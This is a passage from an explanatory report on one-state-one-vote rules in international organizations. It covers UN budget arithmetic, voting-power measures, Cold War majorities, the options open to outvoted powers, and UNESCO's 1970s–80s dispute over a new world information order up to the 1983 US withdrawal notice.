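# Majority votes against great powers in international organizations, from UNESCO to a possible AI compute body

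## How one-state-one-vote bodies decide, and what an outvoted power can do

Many international organizations, which states create by treaty, decide by one-state-one-vote, a rule that gives every member an equal vote whatever its population, wealth or power. The United Nations General Assembly uses this rule, as do UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors oversee the ban on such weapons. The rule lets a coalition of small or weak states change what an organization does over a great power's objection. Majorities have used it to pass decisions on deep-sea minerals, the world's news (the dispute that split UNESCO in the 1970s) and the use of poison gas. The rule has also come up in plans for an international body to control AI compute, the specialized chips and data centres used to train and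 run advanced AI systems, though some of these plans would give certain states heavier votes than others.

The loser in these votes is often a state that the organization can hardly do without, because the state supplies money, territory, technology or military strength. In this report, "outvoted power" means such a state.

A great power's single vote looks oddest when the budget is decided. UN members are legally required to pay assessed contributions, which are shares of the budget. Under the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), the United States owes 22 percent of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027 and China owes 20.004 percent. The Pew Research Center (2025) counts 28 states that owe the minimum of 0.001 percent each. The ten largest payers together owe 72.3 percent. A budget needs a two-thirds vote, which is 129 states if all 193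 take part, and the 129 smallest payers together owe 1.73 percent. On paper, they could set a budget that the other 64 would pay for almost entirely. Schaefer (2012), in *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the U.N. Scale of Assessments*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, used an older scale and put the equivalent share at less than 1.3 percent.

Real votes do not divide so neatly between rich and poor. The possibility of such a split still matters, because everyone who bargains over a budget knows who would win the vote if the bargaining failed.

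The legal basis for one-state-one-vote is sovereign equality, the principle that states have the same legal standing however much they differ in fact. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, sets out this principle, and Article 18 applies it by giving each member one vote in the General Assembly.

### Counting the votes

A simple majority is more than half the votes, or 97 if all 193 members of the Assembly vote. A qualified majority is any higher required share, most often two-thirds, or 129 of 193. The Assembly requires two-thirds for "important questions", including recommendations on peace and security, the election of members to other UN organs, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. A simple majority is enough for other questions.

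These figures assume that everybody votes, which rarely happens. Most such bodies count only members "present and voting", which the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* define as members who cast a yes or no vote. According to the General Assembly's voting record, 157 states voted for the 2025 to 2027 scale of dues, 5 voted against, 2 abstained and 29 did not vote. Only 162 votes therefore counted, and 108 would have carried it, rather than the 129 needed if all 193 members had voted. The 108 smallest payers owe 0.70 percent of the budget. An ordinary resolution can pass with even fewer votes. A majority of members must be present for any decision, so if 97 are present and none abstain, 49 states can pass a resolution for all 193.

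Abstaining under this rule does not help a proposal's opponents, because it lowers the number of yes votes needed to pass it. Where the rule requires a share of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 states, uses this second kind of rule for matters of substance, so 28 members must vote yes no matter how many abstain or are absent.

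A blocking minority is the smallest group that can stop a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, it is 65 states when 193 votes are cast and 55 when 162 are cast. The 65 smallest payers at the UN together owe 0.17 percent of its budget.

Consensus means adopting a decision without a vote because no member formally objects, so one objector among 193 can prevent it. If the rules don't allow a vote when consensus fails, that objector has a veto. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's members should seek consensus on matters of substance, but they can vote if they fail to reach it. The chairman first defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach consensus. If that fails too, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so a lone objector can delay the others by a day.

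Some organizations use weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes, usually by their financial stake. The United States holds 16.05 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm, according to the World Bank's *United States* page, and 16.5 percent in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Some IMF decisions need 85 percent, and all the other members together have 83.5, so the United States can block those decisions alone. A member's share of the votes doesn't always match its power. If three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent, any two of them make a majority, so the smallest has as much power as the others.

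Voting weights also go out of date, and the states they favour may be able to block a correction. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reports that reapplying the 2010 formula would raise China's share by more than 7 percentage points and lower the United States' share by about 2.5, which would end the US veto.

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two separate counts. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote on laws, a proposal needs the support of 55 percent of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 percent of the population (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop the other 24 even if they hold more than 35 percent of the population. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński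 2011) points out that the largest states gain from the population count and the smallest from the state count, at the expense of medium-sized states.

### What a vote can change

On most subjects the General Assembly can only make recommendations, which do not in themselves legally bind states. But members have agreed to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. A substantive decision there needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can veto it. The veto made it easier for the great powers of 1945 to accept equal votes in the Assembly.

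However, the Assembly's decisions on the organization's internal affairs are binding. It approves the budget and sets each member's share, which Article 17 of the Charter obliges the member to pay. It also sets up subsidiary organs. So although a majority cannot give orders to a great power, it can assign international staff to a subject that the power would rather leave alone, and require it to pay part of the cost.

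How well a great power is protected from the majority also depends on whether members are amending a treaty or enlarging a mandate under the existing text. Amendment rules usually protect the great powers. *Chapter XVIII* of the United Nations Charter requires the votes of two-thirds of all members and then ratification by two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since a single vote against an amendment defeats it. But the OPCW's members can also decide "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" by a two-thirds vote. They can therefore add a new task by reading the existing text broadly, even if an amendment to add it would fail. Britain's 2018 proposal to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks passed as a decision of this kind. *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced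 by today's crucial vote* (al-bab, 2018) reports the vote as 82 to 24.

The losing side can always object that the majority has amended the treaty without calling it an amendment. Sometimes the objection is right, but a neutral judge is seldom easy to find. In the General Assembly, the members judge the objection themselves, so the majority largely decides how far majority rule extends. They vote on a motion challenging the Assembly's competence before they vote on the proposal, and a simple majority can add new categories to the list of questions that require a two-thirds majority.

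### The power of one vote

In 1946, Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of how much one equal vote is worth, with the General Assembly in mind, according to *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007). It is the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome when all the others vote at random.

Take 193 members and a simple majority. One state's vote decides only if the other 192 split 96 to 96. If each of them in effect tosses a fair coin, the chance of that split is the number of ways to choose 96 states out of 192, divided by 2 to the power 192. For *n* members a standard approximation for large factorials reduces this to

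√(2 / (π*n*)),

which for *n* = 193 is about 0.057, or 5.7 percent. The figure is the same for the United States as for Tuvalu.

The coin-tossing model describes real voting poorly. Under a two-thirds rule, one state decides the outcome only if the others split 128 to 64, and the model puts the chance of that at about one in a million. States tossing coins would almost never produce a two-thirds majority, but real states do so routinely, as in the 157 to 5 vote on the scale of dues. Życzkowski and Słomczyński acknowledge that the formula assumes uncorrelated votes. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested random voting against American and European elections and rejected it. They found that as the number of voters *n* grew, the chance of a decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, much faster than 1/√*n*. Their voters were citizens, not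 governments, so the result is evidence against the assumption but doesn't provide a better estimate for the UN.

Correlation between votes matters most when states arrange it. Suppose that twenty of the 193 states always vote together and the rest still toss coins. The bloc then decides the outcome whenever between 77 and 96 of the other 173 vote yes, which happens about 87 percent of the time. States that had little influence separately come close to controlling the result together. The formal equality of votes therefore means rather little if a great power can bring nineteen others with it, and the same is true of a coalition of weak states. Blocs do not last forever, however. In a separate paper on coalitions, Andrew Gelman describes voters who continually form and disband them to keep their voting power.

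### Majorities change hands

The first standing majority in the United Nations was Western. Twenty of the 51 founding members were Latin American republics, most of which sided with the United States on early Cold War questions. The Soviet Union could rely on about five votes, including its own, but needed about twenty to block a two-thirds decision in the General Assembly. It relied instead on its veto in the Security Council, which the majority found a way around in 1950.

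In June 1950 the Council was able to back the defence of South Korea only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. When he returned in August, the Council could take no further action. On 3 November the Assembly, at American urging, adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. Under the resolution, if a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly may take the matter up at once, if necessary in an emergency special session at 24 hours' notice, and recommend collective measures. For a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, these may include armed force. Soviet diplomats called the resolution a breach of the Charter, and they had some basis for this, because Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question of peace and security "on which action is necessary". The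 majority read "action" narrowly, and its reading prevailed. The Assembly did not amend the Charter, because an amendment would have needed Soviet ratification.

The Assembly soon used Uniting for Peace against two countries that had supported its creation. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed resolutions against the attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and sent a peacekeeping force.

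Meanwhile the membership grew from 60 at the end of 1950 to 76 in 1955, 99 in 1960 and 127 in 1970. Most of the newcomers after 1955 were former colonies in Africa and Asia. In December 1960 the Assembly called for a speedy end to colonial rule by 89 votes to none, with the United States, Britain and France abstaining. Three years later the new majority voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27. Of the five permanent members, only China, whose seat the Nationalist government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour. All five nevertheless ratified the change by 1965, although any one of them could have blocked it by refusing to ratify it. States are evidently less comfortable using a legal veto when most of the world is watching and wants the change.

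The contest over China's seat shows this shift. From 1961 the United States and its allies kept the Communist government in Beijing out by having the Assembly treat the matter as an "important question", which required a two-thirds majority. In 1970 Beijing's supporters won the vote 51 to 49 but fell short of two-thirds. A year later the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against requiring two-thirds again, then seated Beijing by 76 to 35.

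### Answers open to an outvoted power

The usual terms for a discontented member's options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change the organization from within. A credible threat to leave makes the other members listen, but a member that leaves too readily gives up its chance to persuade them. States have responded in several ways, some of which combine exit and voice.

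An outvoted power's mildest option is to bargain, either over the text of a decision or over the rule for making it. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the American share of UN budgets to 20 percent unless members received votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions. The General Assembly never granted this, but in December 1986 it agreed that a committee working by consensus should settle the outline of the budget. That gave the United States, the largest contributor, much of what it wanted and kept the one-state-one-vote rule.

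As that episode suggests, a state bargains better when it can withhold money. Withholding means refusing to pay all or part of an assessed contribution while remaining a member. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN force at Suez, and both it and France refused to pay for a later force in the Congo. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that these were expenses of the organization, which members had to bear. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member whose arrears reach two full years' dues loses its vote in the Assembly, and by 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than that. The United States demanded the penalty. The other members did not want to force a rupture, so the Assembly went through almost an entire session without voting, and in 1965 the United States dropped its demand.

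Later the United States became the chief withholder. Congress capped U.S. peacekeeping payments at 25 percent in the 1990s, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), although the present assessment is 26.15 percent. *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, from a newsletter on UN affairs, attributes more than two-thirds of all unpaid contributions to the United States and discusses whether Article 19 might now apply to it. The penalty is weak against a large debtor, which loses one vote in 193, the same as a state owing 0.001 percent. The leverage that comes with paying is worth far more, and American officials seem to know this. Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025) recounts that Washington opposed a proposal to cap any state's share at 10 percent because it feared losing influence.

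An outvoted power can also pay its dues but refuse to cooperate. On 1 November 1950, after a Soviet veto in the Security Council, the UN General Assembly voted 46 to 5 to extend the term of Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General. Soviet officials then refused to deal with him as Secretary-General, and he announced his resignation two years later. This method suits a state whose territory, data or consent the organization needs for its daily work.

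An outvoted power can also press other members to switch their votes. Equal votes make this easier than it sounds, because the vote of a small state that depends on aid counts as much as Japan's. American critics of the UN disagree about whether to target the institution or its members. Better World Campaign's *UN Explained 2025 General Assembly* (2025), a brief from a group that lobbies for US support of the UN, describes some who would punish the institution by withholding funds. It cites against them a Heritage Foundation report that found it more effective to take up the matter with each country separately.

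An outvoted state can also withdraw entirely. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO in 1952 and 1953, complaining that it had become an instrument of American policy. UNESCO's constitution had no clause on withdrawal at the time, and the agency continued to regard them as members. All three resumed their places in 1954, the year after Stalin's death and the year the Soviet Union joined. Their absence had not changed the majority in UNESCO, and they gave up little by returning. Decolonization changed that majority within a decade, and since they were participating again, they could benefit from the change.

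The most demanding response is to found a rival body, which takes money, partners and patience. China did this in finance, though its complaint there was about how votes were weighted, not about equal votes. It led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. Votes in the bank depend largely on members' capital, and China is the largest shareholder. Few outvoted powers have the means to do the same. Hirschman saw a further difficulty with leaving an organization whose output reaches everyone, members or not. A state that leaves the OPCW can stop paying for its investigations, but its departure does not change whom the findings name.

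## The campaign for a new information order in UNESCO, 1970–1983

In the 1970s developing countries held most of the votes in UNESCO and used the agency to press for a "new world information and communication order" (NWICO). They wanted poor countries to have the means to produce and send their own news, and more influence over how the rest of the world saw them. The Non-Aligned Movement, an association of states that had joined neither Cold War alliance, led the campaign. Much of the Western press came to see it as an attack on press freedom, and the United States and Britain gave it as one of their reasons for leaving UNESCO in the 1980s.

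UNESCO's General Conference decides most questions by simple majority, but it adopted the main texts of the campaign for a new information order without a vote, and American negotiators had written some of the wording. Two votes at the 1980 conference in Belgrade did go against Western states, and the prospect of losing a vote also influenced what they accepted without one. UNESCO's records therefore only partly support the usual account, which is that the majority simply imposed the new order on the West. Cyril Townsend, a Conservative MP, expressed a similar view in the House of Commons in December 1980, when he said that "Britain and the West suffered a defeat of catastrophic proportions" at Belgrade, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament.

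### What the developing countries complained of

Most developing countries relied for foreign news on four Western agencies: Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI) in the United States, Reuters in Britain and Agence France-Presse in France. *Training Third World Journalists* (Garner, 1985), a paper written at the US State Department's Foreign Service Institute, quotes Frank Campbell, Guyana's information minister, on this reliance. Campbell said that until a few years earlier, Reuters had decided what Guyanese knew and thought about events in Trinidad, 350 miles away.

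Sending news was also expensive. The colonial powers had built cables mainly to link their colonies with Europe, so neighbouring countries often had poor connections with each other. At a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in February 1979, governments from Asia and Oceania objected to disproportionate telecommunication tariffs, a scarcity of transmitters and problems with radio frequencies. The UNESCO Director-General's report in the UN General Assembly's *International relations in the sphere of information and mass communication* (1979) sets out their declaration. Frequencies were a particular worry because they are limited and countries with established broadcasters already occupied a large share. The same was true of places in the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation.

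The lack of equipment was the easiest part of the complaint to document. In the early 1960s UNESCO considered ten copies of daily newspapers, five radio receivers and two cinema seats per 100 people a bare minimum. Nearly 70 percent of the world's population, in more than 100 countries, had less, according to the UNESCO report in the UN General Assembly's *Co-operation and assistance in the application and improvement of national information* (1978). Revolutions in Communication's *Global Media development 1940s–1970s* (2025), a textbook chapter, cites a 1962 study that found one newspaper subscription, two radios and half a cinema seat per 100 people in Africa. Americans in 1960 had more than 33 newspaper subscriptions and 70 radios per 100 people. These figures were old by the time of the campaign, but Western governments did not dispute that a large gap remained.

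The evidence on news flows was weaker. Campbell said surveys had found that the major American dailies carried 11 times as much news from developed countries as from developing ones. He said about a quarter of the news from developing countries concerned violence, disasters and other negative subjects, compared with less than 10 percent for developed countries. He named no survey in the passage Garner quotes. Revolutions in Communication reports that at least 80 percent of the world's news, films and broadcasts travelled from North to South, but the chapter cites no study.

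Garner cites two studies against such claims. Wilbur Schramm, an American communications scholar, examined Asian newspapers and radio stations and found that Western agencies sent Asian editors far more stories about developing countries, including far more positive ones, than the editors used. Robert Stevenson, Richard Cole and Donald Shaw, whose work UNESCO partly funded, found that 40 to 50 percent of the news in each developing region came from that region, with 20 to 25 percent from Western Europe and less from North America. Negative topics were much less common than politics, economics, military affairs and sport.

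These findings do not refute Campbell's ratio, because he was describing American newspapers and Stevenson's team studied media in developing countries. They are also consistent with much of the complaint about dependence, since a Kenyan newspaper could have filled half its columns with African news and still have bought the reports from London or Paris. Stevenson's team found that government news agencies in developing countries chose Western agency copy because it was more current, less ideological and better written, and that developing regions heard very little about one another. The evidence was therefore fairly good for dependence, but not for the claim that Western agencies slanted the news against poor countries.

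Western governments accepted a good part of this and disagreed mostly about the remedies. A confidential British brief, *The New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO)*, acknowledges an imbalance in the quantity of information flowing between developed and developing countries.

### From Algiers to Nairobi, 1973–1976

Accounts of the campaign generally begin with the Non-Aligned Movement's fourth summit, in Algiers in 1973. The leaders there made two proposals, neither of which threatened Western newspapers. They called on members to reorganize communication channels that they described as "the legacy of the colonial past", and they wanted joint action to revise international agreements in order to review press cable rates and make communication faster and cheaper.

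The language of a new order came later. John Reinhardt, who led the American delegation to UNESCO's 1978 conference, told a congressional hearing that it had emerged from the Movement's deliberations no earlier than 1976 (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *UNESCO and Freedom of Information*, 1979). In 1976 the Movement held a symposium on information in Tunis and founded a pool of news agencies in New Delhi. Its Colombo summit that August declared a new information order as important as the new international economic order, the developing countries' programme for changing the terms of trade and finance. *Revisiting 45 years of history in communication policies*, from WACC, a Christian organization that campaigns on communication rights, treats these meetings as the opening stage of the campaign.

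Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun a different effort. In 1970 UNESCO affirmed that using the media for propaganda on behalf of war, racialism and hatred among nations was inadmissible. In 1972 it called for a draft declaration on the principles to govern the mass media, and issued guiding principles on satellite broadcasting, implying that a broadcaster needed the receiving government's prior consent. An intergovernmental meeting in Paris revised the draft in December 1975. A Soviet proposal from that year, quoted in Revolutions in Communication, would have made each state answerable for the international activities of media under its jurisdiction.

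Under that clause, a government that disliked an article in a foreign newspaper could have complained to the newspaper's home government, which would have been responsible for the article. To meet that responsibility, the home government would have needed power over what newspapers published. The Soviet government already had such power, but the American constitution forbids it. According to Díez's *Unesco in the International Press (1974-1984)*, the proposal also involved a government's right to correct information it considered inaccurate or tendentious.

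Media owners began their opposition before any vote. In July 1974 a group of experts met in Bogotá to prepare a conference on communication policies in Latin America and the Caribbean. They recommended wider public access to the media and more use of them for education, and did not propose replacing private media with state monopolies. Associations of publishers and broadcasters nevertheless treated their report as a threat and campaigned against it. UNESCO then declined to recognize the report, and the Director-General's office called it partisan and unfortunate. Díez takes this history from Roger Heacock's 1977 study of the press coverage, which attributes UNESCO's retreat to the owners' pressure. The conference met in San José, Costa Rica, in July 1976 and recommended that UNESCO study a regional news exchange.

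The Soviet draft came before the General Conference at Nairobi in October and November 1976. *Bericht über die 19. Generalkonferenz der UNESCO* (1976), a confidential Swiss report in the Dodis archive of Swiss diplomatic documents, records that Switzerland opposed the draft because it believed the text undermined press freedom. The United States also found it unacceptable, and promised to help developing countries with their communications. The conference did not adopt the draft, but asked for another revision and instructed the Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, to study the problems of communication as a whole. Developing countries and the Soviet bloc together had more than enough votes to pass a declaration, so the two-year delay suggests that many of them wanted one that Western governments would accept.

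### The Mass Media Declaration of 1978

The next General Conference met in Paris and adopted the Mass Media Declaration by acclamation, as nobody asked for a vote. UNESCO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles concerning the Contribution to the Mass Media* (1978) is dated 22 November, although Homberg's *Die Mass Media Declaration (1978)* gives 28 November, the closing day of the conference. The Declaration is not a treaty, so states neither ratified it nor took on legal duties under it.

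Negotiators had removed the clause on state responsibility and, Garner writes, all references to governmental interference in the free flow of news. The American delegation joined the consensus, and Tony Hall, the congressman who opened the 1979 hearing, said it had "sacrificed nothing that would inhibit press freedom".

The developing countries won recognition for their goal. Members declared that lasting peace required "a new equilibrium and greater reciprocity" in the flow of information, and that media in developing countries should have the resources to grow. The Declaration also upholds freedom of opinion, expression and information, and holds that only multiple sources can guarantee objectivity. One article recommends publishing the views of parties who consider reports about them wrong or prejudiced. This is weaker than the right to rectify that the Soviet Union had sought, because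 no government can enforce it.

The central formula in these texts was "a free flow and a wider and better balanced dissemination" of information. Free flow, the older American doctrine, means that governments should not obstruct information crossing borders. Balanced flow means that countries should be able to send information as well as receive it. The two ideas are compatible if balance comes from building up the weaker side, with cheaper cables, more transmitters and trained reporters, but they conflict if governments seek balance by restricting what the stronger side sends. The negotiators favoured building up the weaker side by putting "free" and "wider" next to "balanced", but they did not quite rule out restrictions.

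American negotiators also worked on the resolutions about the new order. Reinhardt told Congress that they had supplied the words "more just and more effective", chosen to imply that the new order would develop from the existing one rather than break with it. They had also tied the new order to international peace and based it on the "free circulation" of information. The UN General Assembly approved this language without a vote on 18 December 1978, in its resolution *International relations in the sphere of information and mass communications* (1978). In a parallel UNESCO resolution, the goal of changing developing countries' "situation of dependence" became one of reaching "relationships of interdependence and cooperation".

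Reinhardt was defending his own work before a committee, so he emphasized what he had won. In the Director-General's report, the phrase in UNESCO's main resolution on the subject is "more just and more balanced", and the resolution also calls for national communication systems in developing countries. But the Non-Aligned summit at Havana in September 1979 also welcomed the Declaration as a positive outcome, so both sides thought they had gained something. The critics were mostly journalists. According to Revolutions in Communication, the Washington Post complained that the Declaration accepted the idea that governments may set the media's agenda, even if this particular agenda was not so bad.

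### The MacBride report and the Belgrade conference

To carry out the study ordered at Nairobi, M'Bow set up a 16-member commission in 1977. Its chairman was Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister who had won the Nobel and Lenin peace prizes. The members came from every region and both sides of the Cold War, and included Elie Abel, an American professor of communication. At American urging, UNESCO's 1978 conference asked the commission to concentrate on concrete, practical measures. The United States then sent the commission a list of such measures, on subjects including international tariffs and postal rates.

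M'Bow received the finished report, *Many Voices, One World*, in February 1980. MacBride and his colleagues argued that unequal flows of communication were making developing countries more dependent on the cultural products of the industrial West. They recommended that every country establish a national news agency, a broadcasting network, training facilities and book production. Their call for less commercialism in the media alarmed publishers. But they admitted they could not propose a global strategy for bringing in the new order. The Italian newspaper La Stampa called the report a compromise that both satisfied and disappointed, but still a large step forward.

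The General Conference considered the report at Belgrade in the autumn of 1980 and passed four resolutions on the new order. The table follows the British government's summary in *Background and References*.

| Subject of the resolution | How it passed | What Britain did |
|---|---|---|
| A study to define the principles of the new order, proposed by Venezuela | By vote | Voted against, with Switzerland, Japan, Canada and New Zealand |
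| Follow-up to the 1978 Declaration, proposed by the Soviet Union | 68 votes to 1, with 27 abstentions | Abstained |
| The MacBride report | By consensus | Joined, with strong reservations |
| A programme to develop communications | By consensus | Joined willingly |

The United States is not listed among the opponents of the Venezuelan resolution, and the summary does not name the one state that opposed the Soviet proposal. With 27 states abstaining, 35 votes would have been enough to pass that proposal.

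Britain's experience with the MacBride resolution best shows what consensus meant in practice. Britain objected mainly to the resolution's sixth part, a list of "considerations" on which the new order could rest. The list included freedom of the press and of journalists, though it described journalists' freedom as inseparable from responsibility. Peter Blaker, the minister who had led for Britain at Belgrade, told the Commons that the list stressed the rights and responsibilities of governments too much and those of individuals too little. British officials also objected that delegates had drafted it in a few hasty sessions after the commission had worked on the subject for two years.

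Before the conference, Britain had twice called together the United States, West Germany, France, Japan and three smaller European states to look for a common position, but did not get one. According to the official brief in *Relations between Hong Kong and the United Nations* (1981), Britain joined the consensus "with extreme reluctance" and only because it could find no other country to oppose or abstain with it. Blaker said much the same in public, adding that avoiding a vote was not the same as total agreement. He repeated his "strong reservations" the following month in a written answer, recorded in Hansard (1981).

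Britain could only have forced a vote and lost if it had objected, so its agreement is weak evidence that it approved, and Townsend had some reason to call the result a defeat. However, the majority had also made concessions to avoid a vote, most obviously on the state responsibility clause in 1978. Developing countries needed more than a resolution, since the agencies, satellites and money they wanted access to were largely Western. According to the UN record of a 1983 committee debate, one participant accepted that a new order could rest only on a consensus of industrialized and developing countries.

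American journalists gave these concessions little weight. The National News Council, an independent American press monitor, examined coverage of Belgrade and found that 80 percent of the news stories came from AP and UPI. Both were among the few news agencies on which dependence was in dispute. Of 181 editorials, 158 were very hostile to UNESCO's policy on information and 27 called for the United States to leave. The council also criticized the coverage for ignoring UNESCO's work on literacy and historical monuments, and for failing to present other views alongside those of the Western media.

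### The communication development programme

The fourth Belgrade resolution created the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC), which was to help developing countries build communication systems and train staff. It began as an American alternative to an international fund that some Non-Aligned governments wanted members to finance through higher dues or voluntary payments to UNESCO. The United States did not want to pay into such a fund or let UNESCO control it. At the 1978 conference, Reinhardt proposed a consultative group that would match the needs of developing countries with money and equipment that governments and private companies might offer.

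The conference unanimously agreed that a planning meeting should work out arrangements. Reinhardt told Congress that Non-Aligned leaders had helped to draft and pass that resolution. Revolutions in Communication describes the reception of the American offer as flat, because developing countries also wanted their principles recognized. Both descriptions may be right, since countries give up little by accepting an offer. Experts from some 30 countries were due to do preparatory work in Washington in November 1979. A conference in Paris the following April recommended the programme by consensus, as Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, reported in Hansard.

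The resolution reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Co-operation and assistance in the application and improvement of national information* (1980) gave each side some of what it wanted. The United States got a programme that would bring projects and donors together. But a council of 35 states, elected by the General Conference with regard to fair geographical distribution, would run the programme and decide how to spend any money donors gave it. The council was to give priority to seeking consensus. The Director-General was also to explore turning the programme's finances into an international fund, so the developing countries had not dropped that idea. The delegates in Paris also deplored "situations of dependence" and called it indispensable to change them, restoring the language of dependence that Reinhardt's delegation had negotiated away two years earlier.

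UNESCO gave the programme $1.75 million from its regular budget for 1981 to 1983. Britain alone had allocated over £27 million to communications aid in 1979. American communications aid reached $500 million a year at one point in the 1980s, mostly as loans for satellite ground stations and other telecommunications equipment. Garner explains that American support for the programme dwindled as the programme became part of UNESCO and, in Washington's view, more political. He recommended that the United States bypass it when helping developing countries. The majority had gained a say in allocating aid, but it could not make donors send their aid through UNESCO.

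### Three different interests

The strongest part of the Non-Aligned case was the argument, made by delegates from developing countries, that information did not really flow freely if some countries lacked the capacity to take part on equal terms. Western critics answered that many of the governments asking for balance owned their own countries' media. Henri Pigeat, president of Agence France-Presse from 1979 to 1986, thought this ownership affected their whole idea of news. He argued that leaders who gave their own media the task of promoting development would soon think that foreign media should not get in the way, and would want measures to stop them from doing so. Gauhar, the editor of a magazine sympathetic to the Non-Aligned Movement, replied that people in the Third World were themselves struggling for a free press in their own countries. Many journalists were, but their governments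 cast the votes in UNESCO.

Soviet officials were worried instead about foreign broadcasting. The Soviet Union had begun jamming the Voice of America and the BBC in 1949. A rule making states responsible for their media would have given it grounds for complaint against Washington and London, and would have required little change at home, since it already controlled its own press. A US State Department paper argued that communist governments treated information as a state monopoly because they understood that uncontrolled information from outside was dangerous to them. Soviet officials argued that the media should promote peace and oppose war propaganda, racism and apartheid. Gerald Long, the managing director of Reuters, objected that resolutions to this effect made anyone with a different idea of journalism appear to favour all of these evils.

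Townsend's phrase "Soviet-Third world axis" overstates how close the alliance was. The Soviet clause would not have lowered cable rates. Non-Aligned leaders worked with the United States on the aid proposal, and China joined Western states in opposing a Soviet plan for another conference on the role of the media. Still, the Soviet resolution at Belgrade won 68 votes, which shows that many developing countries were willing to support Moscow when doing so did them no harm.

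Western governments and editors feared that any official definition of responsible or balanced reporting would be used to punish reporting that did not meet it. Blaker admitted that free media trivialized and distorted some things, but accepted this as a consequence of freedom. He said codes of ethics should come from journalists. Defenders of the new order replied that Western states regulated their own media. American law, they noted, had forced NBC to break up its radio network in 1943 and AP to open its membership to all news organizations in 1945. These rules concerned competition, so they do not address the fear of governments judging content, but they show that Americans had recognized concentrated control of news as a problem at home.

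Heacock connected the hostile coverage of 1976 with the commercial interests of agencies and owners who wanted to keep existing patterns of ownership and news flow. The Heritage Foundation's *The IPDC* describes the new order as part of an ideological war on the Western free market in favour of government-controlled media. This description fits the Soviet clause better than it fits a request for cheaper cables.

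### What UNESCO adopted on journalists and state control

The West's greatest fear was that governments would license journalists. The Belgrade conference commissioned studies on journalists despite strong Western protests, and in February 1981 UNESCO sponsored a meeting on a possible commission to protect them. The commission would have issued identity cards, supposedly to keep reporters safe in dangerous places. Some delegates also wanted a committee to draw up ethical rules and decide whether a journalist was practicing the profession legitimately. According to Garner, they nearly won agreement to withdraw the card from anyone who broke the rules. American media organizations led the opposition, and the meeting shelved the matter.

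The MacBride commission had already declined to propose special protection for journalists, because some authority would then have to decide who qualified, and that would open the way to licensing. The General Conference never adopted a licence, an identity card, a binding code of ethics or the clause making states responsible for their media. It did adopt the 1978 Declaration, the list of considerations in the MacBride resolution, the aid programme and the study of principles. Of these, the study gave Western governments the best reason for concern, because the conference had also asked UNESCO to consider producing a formal charter from it. Critics often wrote as if the charter already existed.

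The dispute over identity cards did more to unite Western media than British diplomacy had. In May 1981, 63 publishers, editors and journalists from 21 countries met at Talloires in France and called on UNESCO to give up any attempt to regulate the press. They offered to help media in developing countries with production and training. Non-Aligned governments, meeting that month in Georgetown, Guyana, fully supported UNESCO and denounced a "destabilisation campaign" against it.

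UNESCO's next texts were easier for the West to accept. At an extraordinary session in December 1982, the General Conference recognized that the media could make an important contribution by scrutinizing actions that tended towards abuses of power. A second gathering at Talloires in 1983 welcomed this as support for an independent press. On 25 November 1983 the General Conference passed another resolution on the new order, again by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Questions relating to information*. The following month the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO.

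## American and British withdrawals from UNESCO, 1983–2026

On 28 December 1983 the United States told UNESCO that it would leave at the end of the following year. It was the agency's largest contributor, owing 25 percent of the dues. Britain left a year after the United States. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003. The United States stopped paying its dues in 2011, when the members admitted Palestine. It left at the end of 2018, came back in 2023, and in July 2025 gave notice that it would leave again.

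Within six years of the first notice of withdrawal, UNESCO had dropped most of what the United States objected to, although the American departure was only one of several causes. The second round has not reversed the decision that provoked it, the admission of Palestine as a member.

### The notice of December 1983

The State Department justified the withdrawal by saying that UNESCO had politicized almost every subject it dealt with, had shown hostility to free markets and a free press, and had let its budget grow without restraint. *United States informs UNESCO of intent to withdraw*, a news item from the time, also reports the reply of Director-General M'Bow, who asked Washington to distinguish between the opinions of individual members and the activities of UNESCO itself. Every member state can speak and vote at UNESCO, and delegates say many things that the organization never acts on.

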